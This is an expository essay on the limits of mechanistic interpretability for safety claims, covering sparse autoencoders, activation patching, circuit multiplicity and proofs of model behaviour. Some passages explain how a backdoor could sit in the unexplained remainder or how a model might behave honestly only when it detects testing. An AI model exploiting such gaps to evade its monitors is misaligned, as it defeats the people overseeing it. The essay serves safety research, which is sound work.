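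Larger dictionaries also merge features that the model may keep separate. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every object, but each object needs two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", each object needs only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The SAE's loss falls even though its latents match the model's own features less closely.

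Leask and colleagues looked for merging in practice by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of such pieces picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The pieces accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so the decomposition was meaningful but far from exact.

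Uniqueness held up fairly well in GPT-2, where dictionaries of the same size shared 94% of their latents by the 0.7 standard, but it seems to fail in larger models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. It also cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on several standard tests, including how easy the latents were to explain. This suggests that a dictionary can look interpretable without learning much about the model.

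Leask and colleagues studied only two models, with dictionaries much smaller than the largest ones, and they still consider SAEs useful. But making dictionaries larger probably won't be enough to produce a complete list. In GPT-2, going from 768 latents to 98,304 cut the reconstruction error by 58%, but the last doubling cut it by only 6%. Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fitted much better if they assumed that some error would remain however many latents were used. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

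### What the reconstruction error costs

A researcher can measure how much the error matters by putting $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and letting the model finish its calculation. The model then predicts the next token less well. Many papers report the damage as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activations set to zero.

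Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. The GPT-2 dictionary with 768 latents scores 91.5%, even though it lacks hundreds of latents found in the next larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

The two figures differ so much because a language model's loss falls steeply early in training and then very slowly. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. A small model trained by Goodfire reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and finished at 2.71. On a scale where uniform guessing is 0% and the finished model is 100%, a loss of 3.02 is 96%. The last 4% took the remaining 92% of training and presumably includes most of the subtler things the model learned.

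Lost compute is therefore the less misleading measure, though it is harder to calculate because it requires a curve of loss against training compute. Like any average over text, it also does not show which abilities the model has lost.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the dictionary had found the right units. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation, and so reconstruct each one with a single active latent. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table from which nobody would learn anything.

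### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Reconstruction might matter less if the latents were good enough for practical work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by comparing how well SAEs and a linear probe on the raw activations could detect prompts in which a user intends harm. They expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts and the SAEs to generalize better to unfamiliar ones, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

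The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

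The linear probe had an AUC-ROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A score of 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A classifier that used a single latent couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 latents, it did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

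Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's *reconstructions*. Its score was 0.002 lower than the raw-activation probe's on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. It would misrank about one pair of unfamiliar prompts in twenty, compared with about one in a thousand for the raw-activation probe. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, and someone who checked only familiar prompts would hardly have noticed.

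One defense of SAEs against this result is that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. Another is that the SAEs helped the probe. The team used them to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and removed this and other giveaways before training the classifiers. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such patterns similarly well.

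A better defence of SAEs is that, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples, which nobody has for a danger that nobody has thought of. A researcher can browse an SAE's latents and may find something unexpected. This is a good reason to keep using SAEs for exploration, but researchers can't find information that the dictionary has left out.

DeepMind's team moved away from basic research on SAEs after this work, citing similar failures elsewhere. It doubted that SAEs would transform the field, though it did not consider them useless.

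### Newer dictionaries and transcoders

Some of these faults may be fixable, including absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for dangerous pathogens might not fire on anthrax because a latent for anthrax can represent both meanings with a smaller sparsity penalty. Anyone who used the general latent as an alarm would then miss anthrax, and the latent's description would not mention this gap. Smith and colleagues regard Matryoshka SAEs, which change the loss fairly little, as substantial progress on this problem. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

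When transcoders replaced the MLPs in Anthropic's attribution graph work, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time at best. Some newer results are much better. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters and its transcoder version agreed on the most probable token 98.7% of the time. That test used only 50 prompts for each stage of the task under study, so it doesn't show how the replacement would behave on text in general.

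*DifFRACT* (2026) applied transcoders to an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. It replaced all 32 MLPs at once, with no error terms to correct the result, and found that on 512 prompts the images were qualitatively the same as the original model's, but not identical. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) had less success with an image classifier. Replacing the last few layers did little harm, but replacing every layer at every position reduced performance.

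Generating a recognisable picture of a dog is a test that tolerates a fair amount of error. Learned features may still be good enough substitutes for neurons when tracing how a model produces a typical output.

### Decomposing the weights

Goodfire has tried a different kind of unit. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break up the model's weights, which are the same for every input, instead of its activations. Their method, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and a remainder:

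$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The subcomponents and a remainder, $\Delta$, add up exactly to the original matrix, and the method is designed to keep $\Delta$ small and unimportant.

Another network estimates how much each subcomponent matters on a given input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the subcomponent by some value between $g_c$ and 1. An essential subcomponent ($g_c = 1$) therefore stays fully on, while an unimportant one ($g_c = 0$) can be on, off or anywhere in between. If the estimates are right, the model's output should stay the same under every permitted combination of values. Training uses both random combinations and combinations that an adversarial search selects to change the output as much as possible.

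This rule discourages feature splitting. An SAE can replace one broad latent with ten narrow ones, because only the relevant one is active at a time. In VPD, the other nine might be switched back on, and together they would give the wrong output. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed about the same.

The tests of VPD used a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, with an average of 205 at each position in a text. With all the subcomponents on and only the remainders left out, the model performed as well as one trained with 82% of the compute. This fell to 27% when the unimportant subcomponents were randomly turned down, and to between 8% and 12% when only those above an importance threshold stayed on. VPD compares well with the GPT-4 dictionary, which scored 10%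 when it replaced activations at a single layer, but VPD was tested on a vastly smaller model. VPD also balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders trained in the usual way. It no longer had a clear lead when the transcoders were trained on the same objective, though it coped better with changes in how the test was run.

Braun and colleagues studied a model that gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 with everything else switched off. By the usual standards, this small, easily understood circuit would be excellent. But when an adversarial search chose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that took this search into account needed 150 subcomponents, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443. The researchers suspect that many published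 circuits have the same weakness, because few have faced such a test.

The whole decomposition also diverges from the original model under attack, with a KL divergence of 0.8 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. According to a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, the method would also struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token. In its announcement, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about.

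VPD's adversarial search varies which parts of the model are on. This test is much stricter than ordinary ablation, but it covers only the prompts that the researchers run, whereas a safety claim usually has to hold for any prompt.

### What the remainder could hide

An SAE divides an activation into a part it explains and a part it doesn't, $x = \hat{x} + e$. A later neuron with input weights $w$ reads both:

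$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e .$$

Someone who searches the latents for signs of danger examines only the first term. A dangerous mechanism could use the second term, $e$, even if they have described every latent correctly. Adding $e$ back as an error term doesn't reveal what it contains.

A small average error does little to rule out a backdoor that the dictionary misses. Suppose activations have a squared length of 100 and the dictionary leaves an average squared error of 1, or 1%. Suppose also that the model has a backdoor that responds to a trigger phrase found in one input in 10,000, using a direction missing from the dictionary. Even if the backdoor's signal had a squared length of 100, as large as an ordinary activation, it would add only 0.01 to the average error, and it would add nothing if the trigger never occurred in the test data.

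VPD has an advantage here because its parts and remainders add up to the actual weights, so a backdoor must be somewhere in the sum. But if the backdoor's trigger is missing from the data, nothing in the training pushes VPD to isolate it. It could be spread over $\Delta$ and the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that the main experiment classed as unused.

A search through a dictionary can still find real dangers, which interventions can then confirm. If it finds nothing, the researcher has learned only that none of the latents examined appears to represent the danger. To claim that the model will never do something harmful, the researcher would also need a limit on how much the unexplained part can affect the output, for every input the claim covers. Reconstruction error and lost compute don't provide this limit because they are averages over sampled text.

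## Why a successful intervention may not identify the mechanism

Suppose a researcher changes a direction that seems to represent some danger, and the output changes as predicted. This doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour. The intervention may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or several incompatible explanations may predict the same result.

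### A patch that opens an unused route

Because features may be directions, researchers often patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v .$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a patch can mislead. The simplest case has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. Suppose $a$ is +1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The output depends on $b$, but $b$ is 0 on every real input. So neither coordinate helps the network treat the two kinds of input differently.

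Now take a source run with activations (1, 0) and a base run with activations (−1, 0), and patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The projection onto $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the source and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for the base, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$.
2. The patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base.
3. The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

So $b$ is now 1, which never happens on real data, and the output changes. Patching $a$ alone, $b$ alone or both coordinates in full has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on $a$, and $b$ is 0 in both runs. Patching the mixture works only because it carries the difference in $a$ between the inputs into $b$, which affects the output. The change in output is therefore not good evidence that the network uses this direction to represent the kind of input.

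MLP layers have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so neuron activity can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the MLP's output.

Makelov and Lange's team found a real example in the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads send later heads a signal about the position of the repeated name, and one MLP lies between the two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless looked for the position signal there with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. They did the same in the residual stream, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

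| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average, and below zero the patch has helped it. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the part of the direction that nothing reads, and patching the whole layer has the opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches give similar results. (No direction there is disconnected from everything, so the test removed the part that the name mover heads don't read.)

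A direction in the MLP could have an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random matrices. DAS can therefore find an apparent feature in a layer that has learned nothing. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a given position must pass through, and running further checks on any direction found there.

They found the same problem with facts. A patch could make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished without the disconnected part. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact by changing a layer that didn't seem to store it. A developer who overwrites a dangerous fact this way knows how to change the model's answer, but may still not know where the model stores the knowledge.

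### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, accept most of Makelov et al.'s observations but reject the label "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later parts of the model ignore, so even a good feature direction may have a disconnected component.

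Their counterexample uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which maps an input $x$ to three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries the signal, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is clearly the right direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output is removed, patching raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the right direction fails the test.

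This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 1.8 comes from patching with a shortened vector. An ordinary patch uses a vector of length 1, and if we rescale the connected part to that length, the output is 5 again. But the same happens with the illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The toy network outputs a single number, so the connected parts of all directions that affect the output differ only in length. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network this small.

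Wu and colleagues' better objection to the GPT-2 result is that the patch in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They would count that as a failure to find anything, since they routinely saw about 85% in another study. They also point out that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can reflect a very small change in probability. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, and that three parts with effects this large would together change the answer.

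The two sides agree about what each patch does to the output. Makelov and colleagues concede that one could describe the MLP as containing two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. They find this implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating parts. I think that is a good argument, but it is about which explanations are plausible, and the patching results alone don't settle that.

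### How many explanations a small network allows

An intervention may fail to single out one explanation even when there is no unused route. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively.

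The paper's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The question is which method the trained network uses.

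Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR without error when run alone. They then searched each circuit for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such that each gate's value followed correctly from the gates before it. They found about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places where the network might carry it out. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with an IIA of exactly 1, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had tried just one algorithm could have reported a perfect score without any reason to suspect that the other would score just as well.

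Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest didn't single one out. The researchers doubt that anyone should reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one extra node.

These are tiny networks with a lot of spare capacity for a trivial task, so the numbers are weak evidence about language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that networks that learn more tasks are less ambiguous, but nobody has shown that the ambiguity goes away.

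### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by penalising a search for reusing connections it had already chosen. For the indirect object task, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with all other connections set to zero. They share only 96 connections. By my calculation, random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

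Chen and colleagues' results don't fully establish their conclusion that, in normal operation, a model has several largely separate mechanisms for the same task. Their search learns which connections to select and tests them with the rest of the model switched off, so it could assemble a route that the intact model barely uses, much as DAS did in the MLP. Removing the first circuit from the full model also reduced accuracy to 46%, roughly chance, although most of the second circuit was still there. So the second circuit can do the task alone, but it doesn't simply take over when the first is missing.

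Goodfire's essay on neurons describes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar", but without a group of 18 neurons, it answers "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested how many neurons in such a group are necessary, using groups of 12 in three smaller models. A group that size has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

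When the 12 neurons took their activations from a simpler question about the film's main character, the models switched to "Simba", and similar patches worked for most of the other riddles. Patching random neurons never had this effect. But in one model, as few as four neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

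In another experiment, he found a group of neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the group's activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Someone using only zero ablation might have called the group a geography circuit.

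Different circuits can also be versions of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but they worked almost as well on each other's words as on their own. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected that difference.

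This is good evidence that circuits can differ in structure without differing in mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The level of detail also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent but looked much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent.

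### Mappings that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm through a mapping between their states. DAS restricts that mapping to rotations of the activations, but the general definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every network matches every algorithm that solves the same task, under fairly mild assumptions.

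Suppose a network adds $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the activations at some layer still contain enough information to recover all three numbers. A sufficiently flexible mapping can recover them, calculate $S = x + y$ itself, and use $S$ as one of its coordinates. After a swap changes $S$, the mapping has to turn its coordinates back into activations. It can calculate the new $S + z$ and pick activations that make the rest of the network output that number. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, even if the network never computes $x + y$.

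The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Each layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At each layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The last assumption mattered little in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect object task, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% because the mappings had learned to do the task themselves. On a simpler task about matching pairs, mappings for a small untrained network also learned the task, and reached over 80%.

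Rotations gave more plausible results. In the largest language model tested, their scores roughly followed the model's progress and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so a rotation may also learn some of the task.

Sutter and colleagues say their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting. One mapping they tested had low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on names that weren't in its training data. Testing on new kinds of input and on an untrained copy of the network therefore seem like sensible minimum checks, since both take little compute.

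The result is a particular problem for detecting deception. Suppose one algorithm answers honestly, and another answers honestly only because it detects that it is being tested. If they give the same outputs on the inputs studied, an unrestricted mapping could match both to the same network. Interpretability was supposed to help when outputs can't distinguish the two, but a perfect IIA under such a mapping wouldn't show which one the network implements.

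### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Economists have long had to argue about causes from incomplete evidence, and they expect each other to state the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

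- Circuit completeness: the parts under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel routes.
- Metric sufficiency: the measure of the output reflects the property that the claim is about.

In GPT-2, an intervention can succeed without identifying the mechanism. Backup heads take over when the name mover heads are missing, so a circuit that omits the backup heads is incomplete. A patch in the MLP activated a normally dormant pathway. The logit difference may also fall without changing the model's answer.

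Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and report that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. This evidence is limited because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether the rest of the paper has such a section. A smaller audit, in which one person coded the main text of ten papers, also found no dedicated sections, but six of the papers discussed their assumptions to some extent. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the results don't show how common the problem is in the field.

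The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it treated a good test score as if it established a cause. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a good test score this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

The proposal doesn't depend on these numbers. Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, but it shows critics what to test. Lin and Liu ask authors to test at least one assumption and to explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. That would help anyone reviewing a safety claim, provided it doesn't become boilerplate.

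Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. A new kind of intervention can rule out some of these hypotheses, even though they all passed the earlier tests. Researchers can then state what remains uncertain by reporting all the surviving hypotheses and saying which further experiment would narrow the set.

### Three ways to live with several explanations

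Restricting the mappings to simple ones deals with the worst of the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, but not with the others. The illusory direction in the MLP was a single straight line, about as simple as a mapping can be, and Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations without elaborate mappings. There is also evidence that models represent some things non-linearly, so a developer who searches only for linear features could miss a dangerous one represented in another form.

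**Prediction and control may be enough.** On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be uniquely true as long as it helps people predict or change the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues suggest that accepting this view would largely resolve the argument over illusions, since a direction that DAS finds can still be useful for control. I think this view is right for many engineering problems. If a steering method reduces harmful answers in realistic tests, a developer can use it without knowing whether it works through the model's usual mechanism.

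Joshi and colleagues object that passing a test is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Suppose every harmful prompt in a test set has both a dangerous topic and aggressive wording. "The model refuses because of the topic" and "the model refuses because of the wording" then predict the same result for every prompt and every swap. They predict different results for a polite request for the same dangerous information, which is what an attacker would try next. Adding a few such requests to the test set would help distinguish the two explanations, unlike adding more prompts of the original kind.

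**Several descriptions can be true.** The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so engineers don't need to choose between them. Makou and colleagues' circuits may be somewhat similar, since they can replace each other. But the topic and wording explanations are not, because at least one of them makes false predictions. Before accepting two explanations as equally good, we need to know whether they make the same predictions for every input the safety claim covers.

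### What this does to safety claims

We can know what an intervention does without knowing the mechanism behind the model's normal behavior. If strengthening a direction stops 95 jailbreaks out of 100, it does so whether or not the model normally uses that direction to refuse. Similarly, a claim about how often the altered model fails can rest on tests of that model with suitable prompts. Uncertainty about the circuit is also no reason to ignore a danger that the unaltered model has already shown.

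A successful patch is not enough to show that a model has a certain mechanism. The disconnected-part test, patching the whole layer, comparing the model with an untrained network, and testing on new inputs would each rule out some of the mistakes described above, but none would show that the mechanism is the only one.

Safety claims that depend on there being only one mechanism need further evidence. Disabling one circuit for a dangerous ability might not remove the ability, because other components may compensate (self-repair) or a different circuit may also produce it. An alarm on one circuit may also miss attempts to use the ability through another, so the developer has to test the alarm directly, including against people who are trying to evade it.

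Guaranteeing a universal claim wouldn't require finding the one true explanation. In the XOR network, the 85 circuits disagree about which neurons matter, but they all give the right answer on the four possible pairs of true and false. Anyone who wanted to guarantee those four answers could use any of the circuits, or run the network four times. Nobody can run a language model on every input, and explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on the rest. A single explanation would still be enough if someone could prove how far the model can depart from it on every input that the claim covers.

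## Proofs and statistical bounds built on mechanisms

Researchers have proved limits on how far some very small networks can depart from an explanation. The value of such a proof depends partly on what a developer can learn by testing alone.

### What clean tests allow

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of uses, and a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from the prompts it will meet. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

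$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail three times in 10,000, or about 300,000 times in a billion uses. A bound of one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure. Better statistics won't help much, because a model that fails at a rate of $3/n$ passes all $n$ tests about one time in twenty. A developer also can't safely assume that the true rate is zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that alignment training may leave small failure probabilities. To get a tighter bound from the same number of tests, a developer has to know something else about the model.

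### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used knowledge of a model's mechanism to prove bounds on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a model's weights and computes a number $b$. The other is a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a model proves that its accuracy is at least $b$. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

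The simplest program runs the model on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with sequence length.

A shorter proof uses the model's structure. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. In the sequence 7, 50, 31, 20, for example, the mixture of 7 and 31 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. If the model is right on the related sequences that contain only one of them, it must also be right on this one. The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

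The shortest proofs use the whole mechanism. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4 on average, and the last number in the sequence hardly affects this. The program can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
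|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Whole mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Whole mechanism, without the "mean+diff" trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ by one algebraic step. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, $y$ and $-y + z$, where $y$ lies between −10 and 10 and $z$ between 0 and 1. The sum is $z$, so it is never below 0. But a program that minimises each part separately gets −10 for each, for a total bound of −20, because it lets $y$ be −10 in one part and 10 in the other. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on $y$ can move that dependence into the first part before minimising, which removes nearly all of the error.

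The proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, which allows about 790,000 wrong sequences out of 16.8 million. The model's true accuracy is 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong sequences. Testing 10,000 random sequences would typically bound the failure rate at about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The proof's bound is much looser, but it is certain. To show that the model *never* errs, a proof would have to bound the number of wrong sequences below one.

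The bounds are loose because the explanation leaves out parts of the network. Ordinary ablation sets these parts to fixed or typical values, but a proof has to allow for the most damaging values, an approach Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Their explanation does well by ordinary standards. For example, zeroing the position-dependent part of the attention calculation, which the explanation treats as irrelevant, left accuracy at 99.93%. Yet the proof that relies on the whole explanation guarantees an accuracy of only 70%.

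Small errors also multiply in a worst-case bound. The matrix that determines attention between numbers is nearly a single simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next one, so simplifying the matrix as a whole causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened in a network with one layer. If the worst-case error tripled at each layer, it would grow by a factor of about 200 trillion over 30 layers, even if the real errors mostly cancelled. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why they cancel.

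The bounds are still useful for judging explanations, because among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. The AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents the method as a way to check whether interpretability works.

### Circuits with a proved margin of error

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different, which is that a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous region of inputs. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a region leads to a forbidden output. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and ask the verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

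$$|f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{network}}(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of a chosen image.}$$

Here "within $\varepsilon$" means no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The region contains far more images than anyone could test. To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time. They leave a part out only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

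They compared these circuits with ones from the same search using ordinary tests on three images at a time. The parts are neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other tasks:

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuits that met the condition | Average parts: ordinary circuit | Average parts: proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
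| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Most of the ordinary circuits matched the network on the images tested but failed to match it on at least one very similar image. The proved circuits had only a few more parts, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for an ordinary circuit.

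The result depends heavily on the size of the region. For handwritten digits, increasing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size of a proved circuit from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, out of 31. At that point the circuit is nearly the whole network and explains very little. (Some of the growth may come from the verifier's time limit, since a part stays in if the proof doesn't finish.)

Hadad and colleagues prove a second property, that the circuit stays faithful when the parts outside it are set to any values they could take on inputs in the region. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation had this property between 33% and 63% of the time. A third group of guarantees is about size, such as a proof that removing any set of parts from the circuit would make it unfaithful.

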